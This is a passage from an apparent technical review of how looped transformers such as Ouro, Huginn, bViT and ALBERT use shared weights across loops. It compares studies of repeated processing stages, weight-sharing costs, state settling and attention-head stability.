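Blayney and colleagues attribute the U to Ouro's lack of a coda. In Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae, the coda turns the final state into a next-token prediction, so the block doesn't have to. In Ouro, the last layers of the block must do this, and because they run in every loop, every loop ends with the state in next-token form. Ouro normally runs four loops, and after each of the first three, the early layers of the next loop move the state back out of that form before the middle layers work on it.

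Blayney and colleagues describe this as repeated detokenization, by analogy with the first stage in unlooped models. The analogy holds in that the early layers turn something close to a token into something more abstract, but their input is different in later loops. In an unlooped model, and in Ouro's first loop, the early layers receive the prompt's tokens and join fragments into words. In loop 2 they receive a state that resembles a prediction of the next token, and the fragments may already have been joined. The lens curve can't show whether the early layers still join fragments in later loops. Researchers could test this by blocking attention between the pieces of a word in loop 2 only and checking whether the model still processes the word correctly.

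Ouro's training also encourages the U, because it scores a prediction at the end of every loop. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the objective for the first phase of training Ouro's exit gate, a component that decides after each loop whether to stop. The gate and the rest of the model learn together in this phase:

Loss = Σ p(t) × L(t) − β × H(p), summed over loops t = 1 to 4

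Here L(t) is the next-token error at the end of loop t, and p(t) is the probability that the gate stops there. H(p) is the entropy of these four probabilities, and β sets how much the training rewards spreading them out. Without the entropy term, the gate could put all the probability on one loop, and the other loops' predictions would get no direct training. If the probability were spread evenly, each loop's error would have a weight of one quarter in the loss.

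Either the missing coda or the training objective would produce a U, and Ouro has both, so we can't tell from Ouro which matters more. Testing a model with no coda, trained with a loss on only the last loop, would help to separate their effects. But the objective can't fully explain the repeating attention stages, because Blayney and colleagues trained small models without it and these also developed such stages.

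Wang and Reid measured the same conversion in the larger Ouro 2.6B. They compared logit-lens predictions with the model's final one using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 1.7, 0.5 and 0.1 nats at the ends of loops 1, 2 and 3, but 0.8 one layer before the end of loop 4. That late state was therefore harder to read with the logit lens than the state at the end of loop 2. So part of the rise that marks the refinement stage is a change of format in the last layer rather than a gradual improvement in the prediction.

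The same figures also show progress from loop to loop, which the repeated-stages description leaves out. Each loop puts the state into a form that gives a next-token prediction, and that prediction is closer to the final one each time.

### Independent evidence from Ouro 2.6B

Wang and Reid also found evidence of repeated stages that doesn't depend on attention scores. Earlier research on an unlooped model had found a band of middle layers where researchers could read the concepts the model was using and change its answers by editing those concepts. Using their Jacobian lens, Wang and Reid measured how much of this nameable content each virtual layer held. They found four such bands in Ouro, one in each loop. The content builds up in the middle of a loop, gives way to next-token form at the end, and builds up again in the next loop.

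Their interventions are consistent with this view. They had to reapply a change to a concept in every remaining loop to make it last, because each loop tended to rebuild the original content. This is stronger evidence than similar profiles, since it shows that the middle layers of later loops rebuild the content again instead of passing along an earlier result.

Ouro 2.6B's makers built its 48 layers by duplicating a 24-layer stack and training the result further. Blayney and colleagues found that each half of the block separately follows Llama's attention profile, so attention goes through two full cycles in every loop. Wang and Reid, however, found only one band of content. A complete cycle of mixing doesn't always come with a complete cycle of building up and using meaning, so a matching attention profile can't replace the functional tests.

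In Huginn, Wang and Reid found that the amount of nameable content was roughly level from loop to loop. They found no repeating bands, only a single step when the state entered the coda. Huginn's content, like its attention, departs from the expected pattern, although a four-layer block may be too short for content to build up and fade within a single loop.

### Changes across loops in the same study

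Some results in Blayney and colleagues' own paper differ between loops. Residual entropy changes considerably across Ouro's loops and doesn't closely follow the unlooped pattern in any of them. The researchers suggest that normalisation is responsible, because Ouro rescales the stream at the end of each loop, which interrupts its massive activations. Retrofitted Llama has no such step, and its residual entropy follows the unlooped pattern much more closely.

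This matters for the comparison because low residual entropy marks the compression stage in unlooped models. Each of Ouro's loops looks moderately like Llama in its attention but not in the geometry of its residual stream, which also differs between loops. Blayney and colleagues use probes instead, which is reasonable because a stage should be about what layers do. But it means the looped and unlooped models share a functional middle stage without sharing the geometry that originally defined it.

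Huginn shows a larger change. Probe accuracy on ARC-Easy rises over roughly its first ten loops. Ten loops of its four-layer block make 40 virtual layers, while Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers in total. Information about the right answer accumulates over these loops much as it does over the first half of an unlooped model's layers, which is what we would expect if a single stage spanned several loops.

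Huginn starts from random numbers, so at least some of the rise may come from the early loops clearing out noise that interferes with the probes. Researchers could test this by starting the state from the prelude's output instead. If probe accuracy still took ten loops to level off, the extra loops would be helping to process the question. Huginn can also have an answer before probe accuracy levels off at loop 10, since Wang and Reid could read its answer to a simple factual question from loop 2 or 3.

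Huginn's attention measures stayed close to their starting values, and its layers kept attending in much the same way while the state they worked on improved. Similarly, each round of long division repeats the same few steps but works on a new remainder and adds another digit to the answer. A layer can keep the same job in every loop and still contribute something different each time, so the repeated cycles that Blayney and colleagues found don't rule out progress from one loop to the next.

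## The view that the same weights do different work in different loops

A second view of looped models is that a layer may do one kind of work in an early loop and another kind in a late one, although its weights are identical. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) write in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* that "parameter sharing does not imply functional invariance". They attribute the stages in their model to the interaction between fixed weights and a changing state.

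### How one block can act as several layers

A block's weights fix one function, but a function with bends in it behaves differently in different regions. In an MLP, the bends come from units such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Take a block whose whole state is one number, x, and which has two such units:

x′ = x + 2 × ReLU(2 − x) + ReLU(x − 2)

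Suppose the state x starts at 1. In loop 1, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so x becomes 3. In loop 2, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so x becomes 4. The block computes 4 − x in loop 1 and 2x − 2 in loop 2, as two different layers would. Its function changes only when x moves into a new region, and x stays above 2 from then on, so every further loop computes 2x − 2.

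Attention can change in the same way, because a head computes its attention weights by comparing the tokens' current vectors. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports that steering the state of a frozen loop changes its attention patterns, which in turn change what it computes next.

A block needs extra width to do different work in different loops, because it must contain the units for every loop even though some are idle in each one. To imitate twelve unrelated layers, it needs units for all twelve, plus something in the state to show which layer to imitate. A weight-shared network therefore needs wider layers to reproduce an arbitrary deep network. If looped models work this way, exact weight sharing should hurt narrow models more than wide ones.

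The view also has to mean more than that a layer's response depends on its input, which is true of any nonlinear layer, including those of an unlooped model given different prompts. It is a view about stages only if the differences in response follow the loop number across many inputs and the model's answers depend on them.

### An image classifier with a single block

Byra and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which a single looped block replaces the whole stack of a vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a class token, which gathers information from the patches and goes to the classifier at the end. The looped version, bViT, applies its block as many times as the matching ViT has blocks. They trained both kinds of model from scratch on ImageNet-1K, about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, with the same recipe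 and the same amount of computation.

| Width of token vectors | Block applications | ViT accuracy (parameters) | bViT accuracy (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 78.2% (22.0M) | 68.1% (2.5M) |
| 768 | 12 | 78.9% (86.6M) | 77.9% (8.6M) |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.8% (304.3M) | 80.5% (14.6M) |

Sharing weights lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points at the smallest width, 1.0 at the middle one and 0.3 at the largest. Training the narrow model with 18 steps instead of 12, or with 48 attention heads instead of 6, barely changed its accuracy, but widening it helped steadily. With 12 block applications in total, accuracy also rose with the number of distinct blocks, from 72.9% with two to 76.4% with four and 78.1% with six, which was almost the same as with twelve.

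The width argument predicts this pattern, but a wider block also has more parameters. The accuracies therefore don't show that the extra width holds units for particular steps.

The near-tie at larger widths may also depend on how the models were trained. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with a different training recipe and found gaps of 9.3, 6.4 and 5.8 points at the three sizes. At the middle size, its single-block model scored 76.4%, close to bViT's 77.9%, but its unlooped model scored 82.8%, well above the 78.9% of Byra and colleagues' ViT. So most of the disagreement comes from the unlooped models. Byra and colleagues' recipe may have left their unlooped models below the accuracy they could reach, which would make weight sharing seem to reduce accuracy less than it does. In both studies, though, the gap shrinks as width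 grows.

### What changes from step to step

Each step of bViT is a complete loop, so any stages must occur across loops. The model receives no step number. When Byra and colleagues added a learned vector for each step, accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. A changing state is therefore enough for this level of accuracy.

In the middle-sized bViT, attention and classification develop at different times. Byra and colleagues took 12,419 images with outlined objects and checked, for each head, whether the class token's strongest attention fell on the object. For the best head, it did so most reliably around the middle of the run and less reliably towards the end. They also measured accuracy by stopping the model after each step. Accuracy was low at first, climbed steeply after about step 6, and was still rising while localisation declined. They interpret this as the block first locating the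 object and later working out its class.

The accuracy curve is weaker evidence than the localisation curve, because the classifier normally receives only the final state and may misclassify earlier ones. The latter doesn't depend on the classifier, and it shows that the same heads attend differently at different steps.

*LoopViT* (Shu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable shift on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Attention is broad in the early loops and sparse in the later ones. The paper shows this only with averaged attention maps. The model also adds a learned vector in each loop, so the shift may come partly from that vector.

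For three neurons in the MLP's output layer, Byra and colleagues also generated the images that activated each one most strongly at each step. The early images were mostly simple repeating textures, and the later ones had more structure, much like the progression researchers have seen across the layers of ordinary ViTs. But a neuron responds to a given state in the same way at every step, because its weights are the same. The mapping from image to state changes, since an image at step 12 has already passed through the block eleven times. A neuron can therefore prefer different images at different steps while still detecting the same thing in the state.

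Pruning gives stronger evidence, because it tests what the model needs. Byra and colleagues split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple parts, called directions:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each direction detects one pattern, v, in its input and writes one pattern, u, to its output, with strength σ. These parts are the same at every step. To find out how much direction i matters at step t, they treated that step's use of the matrix as a separate copy and calculated

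importance = average of |σᵢ uᵢᵀ Gₜ vᵢ|

where Gₜ is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to that copy. The result estimates how much the loss would change if the direction became slightly stronger or weaker at that step only.

They then removed the least important directions without retraining. They cut 60% of the directions in the value matrix, which determines what attention copies from each token. Accuracy was about 54% when each step kept the directions most important to it, and about 23% when all steps kept the same set. Separate sets allow more choice overall, which could explain some of this gap. But accuracy fell when they shuffled the sets so that each step received one chosen for another step. The sets were unchanged, so this loss must come from the mismatch between sets and steps.

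The same experiments also show that much of bViT's computation is common to all steps. Many directions were important at nine or more of the twelve steps, far more than random selection would produce. The clearest changes affected the class token, which produces the answer. Its importance rankings changed much more than those of the patch tokens, and its use of the MLP's first matrix reorganised around steps 8 and 9. Step-specific pruning mattered less for the query matrix, which helps determine where attention goes, than for the value matrix.

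In a further experiment, Byra and colleagues froze the trained block and moved it to eight other image datasets. When they trained only a new classifier, accuracy averaged 80.3%. When they also trained one vector per step and added it to the state, about 9,000 numbers in all, the average rose to 84.4%. The block's weights were the same in both cases, so small changes to its input were enough to make its computation more useful for new tasks.

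### Looped and stacked encoders on heart recordings

A looped model and an unlooped one can be similarly accurate but work differently. In *Same path, different walk*, Olszowiec, Byra and colleagues (2026) compared the two on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained a bViT and an ordinary ViT twenty times each, both with twelve block applications and a width of 256.

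The looped model scored 67.11% on a five-way diagnosis task, and the unlooped model scored 67.06% with 8.9 times as many parameters. On a harder task with 44 diagnoses, the looped model was slightly ahead. It was narrower than the version of bViT that lost ten points on ImageNet, so the width that weight sharing requires seems to depend on the task.

Olszowiec and colleagues compared the models' internal states using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two models represent the same pairs of recordings as similar or different. CKA between the looped and unlooped models rose from 0.55 to 0.78 with depth. The looped model's steps matched the unlooped model's layers in order, with step 1 most similar to layer 3, step 6 to layer 8, and steps 10 to 12 all to layer 10. They conclude that "the loop never revisits earlier stages".

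That seems to contradict Blayney and colleagues' finding that every loop repeats the early, middle and late stages. But a one-layer loop can't contain a sequence of stages, so the result doesn't show what happens in Ouro's 24-layer block. It does show that one repeated layer can move through states in much the same order as a stack of separate layers. This match is only weak evidence of similar processing, since two models that transform their inputs gradually could easily line up in order even if their layers had different functions.

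The changes between states were less alike than the states themselves. Olszowiec and colleagues measured the similarity of these changes with a version of CKA, and it did not rise with depth, whereas the similarity between states did. They also measured several properties of the steps, shown here for the 44-diagnosis task.

| Measure | Looped | Unlooped |
|---|---|---|
| Size of last step, relative to the state | 0.104 | 0.212 |
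| Effective number of dimensions at the end | 27.4 | 18.6 |
| Sensitivity of a step to small changes, average | 1.044 | 1.430 |
| Spread of that sensitivity between recordings | 0.008 | 0.160 |

The second row is the number of directions that carry a comparable share of the variation between recordings. Sensitivity is the largest eigenvalue of the step's Jacobian, the matrix describing how a small change in the state before a step affects the state after it. Values above 1 mean that some small differences would grow if the step were repeated.

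The looped model's steps shrank steadily, and its self-similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.99, while the unlooped model's stayed between 0.22 and 0.43. Olszowiec and colleagues attribute this to the block acting on an increasingly settled state. In the ReLU example, too, the block stopped changing its behaviour once the state stayed in one region. If the last few steps are nearly alike, the block's work must change mostly in the earlier ones.

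### ALBERT, an early language model with one shared layer

Researchers looked for differences between repeated layers well before the current looped models. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) modified BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, so that all 12 or 24 layers share one set of weights. Sharing weights and using a smaller word-embedding table reduced the large version from 334 million parameters to 18 million.

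Lan and colleagues plotted the distance and the angle between each layer's input and output. The curves were much smoother than BERT's, but neither fell to zero after 24 layers, so the later applications of the layer still changed the state. Lan and colleagues described the states as "oscillating rather than converging", in contrast to deep equilibrium models. The plots measure only how much the state changed, so they can't show whether the layer did new work or repeated the same adjustment.

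In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained an ALBERT model and examined it throughout training. One attention head developed a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend mainly to themselves or close neighbours. The pattern appeared first at layer 8, then at layer 2, and last at layer 1. For part of training, then, the same head, with the same weights, behaved differently depending on how many times the layer had already run. Some of that difference was temporary, because the pattern eventually appeared at layer 1 too.

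Chiang and colleagues also probed the layers for grammatical information, such as parts of speech. During training, the later layers started out worse than the earliest ones, overtook them, and then declined somewhat. Chiang and colleagues describe the later layers as learning faster, but all the layers had the same weights at every point in training, so only the states they received could differ.

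Other studies found less variety between ALBERT's layers. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) compared groups of similar token vectors with human-defined linguistic concepts. In ALBERT, the match dropped less in the last layers than in models with separate weights, which suggests a weaker late stage. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) attributes ALBERT's poor results on one probing task to its "applying the same non-linear transformation on all layers", but does not test this explanation. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports that attention heads in looped models largely keep their roles from loop to loop.

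Lan and colleagues also compared the effects of sharing different weights. In a base-sized ALBERT, sharing all weights across layers lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 81.6 to 80.1. Sharing only the attention weights left it almost unchanged at 81.7, while sharing only the MLP weights lowered it to 80.2. At least in this model, all twelve layers could use the same attention weights without loss, but not the same MLP weights.

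### What loops gain from weights of their own

If one set of weights could do every loop's work perfectly, letting the weights differ between loops would bring no benefit. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, tested this in language models by giving each loop a small correction, called a low-rank adapter. In loop ℓ, the model uses

W_ℓ = W + B_ℓ A_ℓ

where W is common to all loops and the narrow matrices A_ℓ and B_ℓ belong to one loop. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it has about 1.05 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has 16,384, or 1.6% as many.

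In models with 300 million parameters that loop their whole ten-layer stack, the adapters helped only slightly with two loops but clearly with four and eight. They increased the number of parameters outside the embeddings by 1.1% to 4.3%. Doubling the number of distinct layers increased it by 51.4%, but produced a model that predicted text better than the looped models with adapters for similar training computation. Ekbote and colleagues therefore recommend adapters for saving parameters rather than computation.

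The gain from adapters shows that exact sharing forces a compromise, because training has to find one W for every loop when slightly different ones would work better. It doesn't show what each loop does. Adapters could help a model whose first loop gathers context and whose last sharpens a prediction, even if those differences come entirely from changes in the state, by tuning the weights for each job. They could also help a model in which every loop makes the same kind of correction to a rough answer, by adjusting the size of each correction. Training with adapters may also give the loops different roles that they wouldn't otherwise have.

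The larger gains at higher loop counts could also come from having more parameters. Each loop has its own adapter, so eight loops add four times as many parameters as two. Adding the same number of parameters to the shared weights instead would test whether the gains come from specialisation or from a bigger model.

Bulat and colleagues loosened the sharing differently. Their image model, reViT, uses the same attention weights at every step but stores several MLPs, which they call experts. At step t of L, counting from zero, a small network takes the relative depth t/(L − 1) as input and sets the proportion of each expert to use. The model averages the experts' weights in those proportions and runs the single resulting MLP, so adding experts adds very little computation.

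| Model size | One shared MLP | 2 experts | 4 experts | 8 experts | Unlooped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.6% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 80.2% | 79.9% |
| Base | 76.4% | 81.9% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Large | 78.3% | 83.0% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.1% |

With eight experts, the looped models matched or nearly matched the unlooped ones, even though they used the same attention weights in every loop. This agrees with ALBERT, where sharing the MLP caused most of the drop in performance. The small model also gained the most from going beyond four experts, as we would expect if a narrow block is less able to perform several functions with one set of weights.

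In a model trained to reproduce the output of DINOv2, a pretrained 12-layer image model, the experts divided the depth between them. Each dominant expert covered one unbroken range of steps, with gradual changes between ranges. The training objective did not specify these ranges, but the network that mixes the experts is small and receives only the relative depth, so it would tend to produce smooth, unbroken ranges anyway. Bulat and colleagues' permutation test gives better evidence that the experts are not interchangeable. They kept the experts and the mixing schedule but changed which expert followed which part of the schedule. With four experts, CKA between the model's final output and DINOv2's fell from 0.793 to an average of 0.208, and none of the 23 possible rearrangements did as well as the original.

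Bulat and colleagues' model with no experts, trained on DINOv2's output in the same way, is the most useful comparison for stages under exact sharing. They matched each of its steps to the most similar DINOv2 layer. Later steps matched later layers almost without exception (a rank correlation of 0.969), but the matches stopped at layer 7, whereas with eight experts they reached layer 12. The plain block still followed the order of the teacher's layers, even though only its changing state distinguished one step from another. In this experiment, it covered only a little more than half of those layers and missed the late ones.

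## The view that later loops mostly refine an answer already chosen

A third view is that a looped language model chooses its next token in the first loop or two, and that every later loop repeats the same process with smaller corrections. On this view, the layers within the block may still have different roles, but the loops differ little in what they do.

The view combines claims about how far the state moves in each loop, when the most likely token stops changing, and whether layers keep the same functions across loops, but these claims don't have to be true together. A small change in the state can still change which of two nearly tied tokens is more likely. The most likely token can also stay the same while the layers compute information that is used only for later tokens.

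### Shrinking steps

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, measured how the state moves in a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2. Their model has three recurrent blocks: layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Each block finishes all its loops before the next one starts, and the other eight layers run once.

If x(k) is a token's state after loop k, the next step is

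Δ(k) = x(k+1) − x(k)

In all three blocks, the steps shrank quickly, typically within 5 to 10 loops. The cosine between successive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65 late in training, an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees. Pappone and colleagues describe the steps as increasingly orthogonal and interpret them as fine adjustments rather than repeated pushes in one direction. But orthogonal steps would have a cosine of 0, so successive steps still shared much of their direction.

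Pappone and colleagues divided the length of the state's jump from one block to the next by the average length of a single loop step, and the ratio was well above 1. This doesn't compare the jump with the total movement from looping. If a block took ten steps of length 1 in nearly the same direction and the jump had length 5, the ratio would be 5, even though looping had moved the state further.

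The result fits the view in that new weights produced large changes and repeated weights produced small ones. However, in Ouro and Huginn the state passes through several different layers before any of them runs again, so results from blocks of one or two layers are limited evidence about those models.

Pappone and colleagues also tested when the model could stop looping. One rule stopped it once successive steps were nearly identical. Loosening this rule's threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality, so the skipped loops contributed little to the next token. Another rule stopped the model once the steps were short, but quality declined when the threshold was above 0.001 and dropped sharply at 0.01. Short steps can therefore still affect the prediction while their direction is changing.

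### When the state and the top token settle

The broadest evidence comes from Olszowiec and colleagues, who examined eight looped language models. Four were the 1.4B and 2.6B Ouro base models and their "Thinking" variants, which are tuned for reasoning. The others were Parcae 1.3B, Huginn, LoopUS (a looped conversion of Qwen3 1.7B), and a retrofitted OLMo-2. The prompts included school and competition mathematics, simple arithmetic, and harmful and harmless requests.

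They counted a token's state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones. They also recorded the loop after which the most likely token never changed. The table gives results for the six models without reasoning tuning. The figures for the top token are averages over four sets of prompts.

| Model | Loops run | States that settle | Answer tokens fixed in loop 1 | Share of output change after the token is fixed |
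|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 6 | 10–19% | 80% | 77% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 6 | 93–96% | 89% | 82% |
| Parcae 1.3B | 8 | 100% | 88% | 86% |
| Retrofitted OLMo | 16 | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| LoopUS | 20 | 100% | 33% | 35% |
| Huginn | 16 | 98–99% | 33% | 46% |

Ouro, Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo, including the two Thinking models, settle 76–89% of answer tokens in loop 1. LoopUS reaches 96% by loop 2. Only Huginn settles them gradually, reaching 90% between loops 8 and 11, depending on the prompts.

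A settled state is different from a fixed token. Ouro 1.4B fixes most of its tokens immediately while its state keeps moving. Nearly all of Huginn's states settle, but its top token changes 1.4 to 1.7 times along the way. The settling figures for Ouro are limited because six loops give only five steps. The test therefore compares the fifth step with the first, and the fifth step leads into a loop that Ouro never ran in training.

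The last column measures how much of the total change in the output probabilities comes after the top token is fixed. Olszowiec and colleagues take the high values, 73–88% across Ouro, Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo, as a sign that the loops mostly refine a choice already made. But if a token is fixed in loop 1, its share is automatically 100%, because all the later change comes after that point. The last two columns are therefore close in most models, and the last one adds little independent evidence. It also doesn't measure the size of the change. A token whose probability rises from 0.98 to 0.99 can have the same share as one that rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

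Olszowiec and colleagues found that the gap between the two most likely tokens kept growing, which suggests increasing confidence. *UpLoop* (2026) found something similar in a three-loop model that kept the same top token at most positions. The top token's average probability rose from 0.18 to 0.23 and then to 0.44. The third loop raised it more than the second did, so corrections don't always shrink, although the output layers may simply be better at decoding the final state.

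Problem difficulty had little effect on how often the top token changed between loops. From the easiest to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the number of changes per token varied by less than 0.08 in every model. The exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers in the problems grew from one digit to three.

### Accuracy from loop to loop

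If the later loops only refine a good prediction, accuracy should rise a little and then level off. Olszowiec and colleagues tested this on the tokens of the prompt, where the correct next token is known. Accuracy for Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo followed this pattern, rising 2 to 4 percentage points in the first few loops and then staying flat. Huginn's accuracy rose much more, from 45.4% to 62.0%, with 95% of the gain coming by loops 8 to 10.

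Base Ouro did best near its trained depth of four loops. The 1.4B model's accuracy rose from 53.4% in loop 1 to a peak of 60.5% in loop 3 or 4, then fell to 58.0% in loop 6. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that Ouro has learned "a four-step pipeline, not a process that keeps improving". The decline shows that Ouro's loops don't refine the prediction indefinitely, but it doesn't establish that the four loops do four different jobs. Repeating the same correction too often could also cause the decline, by pushing the state out of the range that the output layer can read.

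The Thinking models mostly got worse with more loops. In the 1.4B version, the later loops turned 9.1% of the predictions from right to wrong and corrected 7.0%. But reasoning tuning trains a model to write answers, so how well it predicts someone else's prompt is a poor guide to what its loops contribute.

### Whether attention heads keep their jobs

Olszowiec and colleagues described each attention head in each loop with eight numbers, which they call its fingerprint. Five give the attention on the token itself, the previous token, the first token, nearby tokens and the more recent half of the text. The others give the average distance the head looks back and two measures of how widely it spreads its attention. They then calculated

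movement ratio = change in a head's fingerprint across loops / difference between heads

A ratio of 0 means heads never change, and a ratio of 1 means a head changes as much between loops as it differs from other heads. The average ratio ranged from 0.02 in the retrofitted OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro 1.4B. In every model, heads kept their identities far more consistently than expected by chance.

About half the movement was a drift common to all heads, and subtracting it lowered Ouro 1.4B's ratio from 0.44 to 0.24. Most of the visible change in that model came between loops 1 and 2, when attention to the first token jumped from almost nothing to its final level in nearly every head. In Ouro and LoopUS, the movement left after subtraction was small and almost the same on every prompt, so it depended on the loop number and not on the content.

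Another test supports the idea that Ouro's first loop differs from the next two. Olszowiec and colleagues gave the models passages that stated the answer to a question. In loop 1, Ouro 1.4B gave the answer about an eighth of the attention it would have received if attention were spread evenly. Within two loops, this rose to about twice the even level. Huginn reached a similar level more gradually, while Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo stayed near the even level throughout.

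All these attention measurements come from the last layer of the recurrent block, which is one of 24 layers in Ouro 1.4B and one of 48 in Ouro 2.6B. In Ouro, this layer finishes converting the state into next-token form at the end of every loop, so it may be the layer least likely to change function between loops. The fingerprint also records where a head attends but not what information it copies. Its eight numbers overlap so much that they amount to only about two independent measurements.

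*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) examines all the shared layers of a smaller design, with 100 heads in five blocks over six loops. Individual heads again kept the same roles across loops, but attention became a little sharper. Average attention entropy fell from 3.00 to 2.77 nats by loop 4, then rose to 2.82.

*SpiralFormer* (2026), by contrast, reports that attention changes systematically from loop to loop, with the largest changes in particular groups of heads. An average over all heads could hide such changes. But SpiralFormer's loops work at different resolutions, which may cause some of the shift. The paper also defines "dynamic" heads as the 40% that change most, so every model would have some by this definition.

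### Why the image models look different

In bViT, the looped image classifier that Byra and colleagues studied, the same heads focus on an object midway through the run and then focus on it less while accuracy is still rising. One possible reason is that bViT's block has a single layer that must do all the processing, while Ouro's processing can be split across 24 layers, so the heads in those layers don't need to change as much.

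Block length doesn't fully explain this, though. Huginn has the shortest block of the eight language models, with four layers, but its movement ratio averages only 0.19, less than half of Ouro 1.4B's. Its prelude and coda, or the repeated injection of the prompt, may keep its heads steady.

Scale is a weaker explanation. The language models have between 1.3 and 3.5 billion parameters, while the base bViT has 8.6 million. The language models are also wider, which should make it easier for one block to do several jobs. Large models may have less need for their heads to change, but their size wouldn't prevent the heads from changing.

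The type of task could matter more. An image classifier gives one answer, and bViT's computation changed mainly for the class token that produces it. A language model makes a prediction at every position, and Ouro's training scores those predictions after every loop, which encourages each loop to complete the same task. The studies also used different methods, since Byra and colleagues tracked attention to objects and pruned the weights. Applying the fingerprint test to a language model with a one-layer block would help separate the effect of block length from that of the task.

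### Agreement with the final answer is not correctness

An answer can settle early and still be wrong. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) tracked Huginn's answers to multiple-choice questions over 32 loops and compared the answer at an earlier loop with the final one. They used 128 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 128 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

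| Test | Starting loop | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 67 |
| MMLU | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 108 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 23 | 27 | 51 | 27 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 99 |

Few answers changed after loop 16, as the refinement view predicts. Between loop 4 and the end, the most common change was from one wrong answer to another. On ARC-Challenge, 101 of the 128 answers changed without any gain in accuracy.

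Much of this instability may come from the multiple-choice format. Huginn had to choose an answer by its letter, and its final accuracy was only 34% on MMLU and 21% on ARC-Challenge. Guessing among four options would give about 25%. On 32 questions from each test, Luo and Yu also scored the full text of every answer, without listing the options in the prompt. Disagreement between intermediate and final answers fell from 36% to 7% on MMLU and from 34% to 6% on ARC-Challenge, so how early an answer appears to settle depends heavily on how the model is tested.

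Luo and Yu also explain how an answer can stay the same while its score keeps changing. Suppose answer a leads rival b by a gap g(b), and the remaining loops raise b's score by u(b) relative to a's. Answer a stays ahead if

u(b) < g(b) for every rival b

If all the scores rise by the same amount, every u(b) is zero and the order can't change. A rival can also gain more than a's smallest lead without catching up. For example, if a leads its rivals by 1, 5 and 6 points and the second rival gains 3, a still wins.

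Score changes shrink in later loops. On MMLU, Luo and Yu measured the squared size of the part of each change that alters comparisons between answers. In Huginn, it fell from 0.61 for four-loop intervals starting at loops 4 to 7 to 0.003 for those starting at loops 24 to 27. In Ouro 1.4B, it fell from 4.05 between loops 1 and 2 to 0.56 between loops 3 and 4.

But the changes can shrink without reinforcing the leading answer. Luo and Yu reassigned the actual score changes among the four answers in all 24 possible orders. If later loops mainly strengthened the current leader, the actual changes should preserve it more often than the reassigned ones. In Huginn, the actual changes preserved the leader less often, 78% against 82% on MMLU and 70% against 77% on ARC-Challenge. Ouro showed no clear difference. These results count against the strongest form of the view, though the Huginn figures also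 come from the letter format, which Huginn handles badly.

### What later loops do after most tokens are fixed

Most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict from the text before them, so they dominate any average over tokens, even though a few difficult tokens may decide whether the solution is right. Easy tokens are especially common in answers the model wrote itself. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the Ouro models fixed 76–89% of answer tokens in loop 1, but only 63–66% of prompt tokens.

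*Learning from Recurrence* shows how much those few tokens can matter. Chen, Elsdon and Goksen retrofitted a 1B OLMo-2 model with a four-layer recurrent block and trained it with an average of four loops. In its solutions to GSM8K training problems, the top token stayed the same through all four loops at 95.6% of positions. Yet the model's score on the GSM8K test rose from 40.9% with one loop to 56.2% with four.

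The solutions averaged about 96 tokens, so the top token changed during looping at about four positions per solution. If these changes were independent and evenly spread, only about 1% of solutions would have none. The changes are probably clustered, and many may affect only the wording, but one different digit or operation can alter everything that follows. When the final token differed from loop 1's top token, it was among loop 1's top five in 99.4% of cases. Later loops therefore usually reordered loop 1's top candidates rather than introducing a new one.

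Readings from a full run also make loop 1 look more capable than it is. The text before each token comes from the four-loop run, and the output layers can read the four-loop states of those earlier tokens. A model that stops after one loop has to build on its own one-loop text and states. Olszowiec and colleagues didn't test a model that stops early.

*Learning from Recurrence* did run other models with one loop. The table lists its GSM8K accuracies next to the shares of tokens that Olszowiec and colleagues found were fixed in loop 1 on the same kind of problem.

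| Model | Answer tokens fixed in loop 1 | Accuracy with one loop | Accuracy with more loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 82–90% | 26.2% | 79.7% (4 loops) |
| Retrofitted OLMo | 87% | 29.5% | 45.9% (16 loops) |
| LoopUS | 36% | 0.1% | 48.8% (8 loops) |
| Huginn | 29% | 0.0% | 32.4% (32 loops) |

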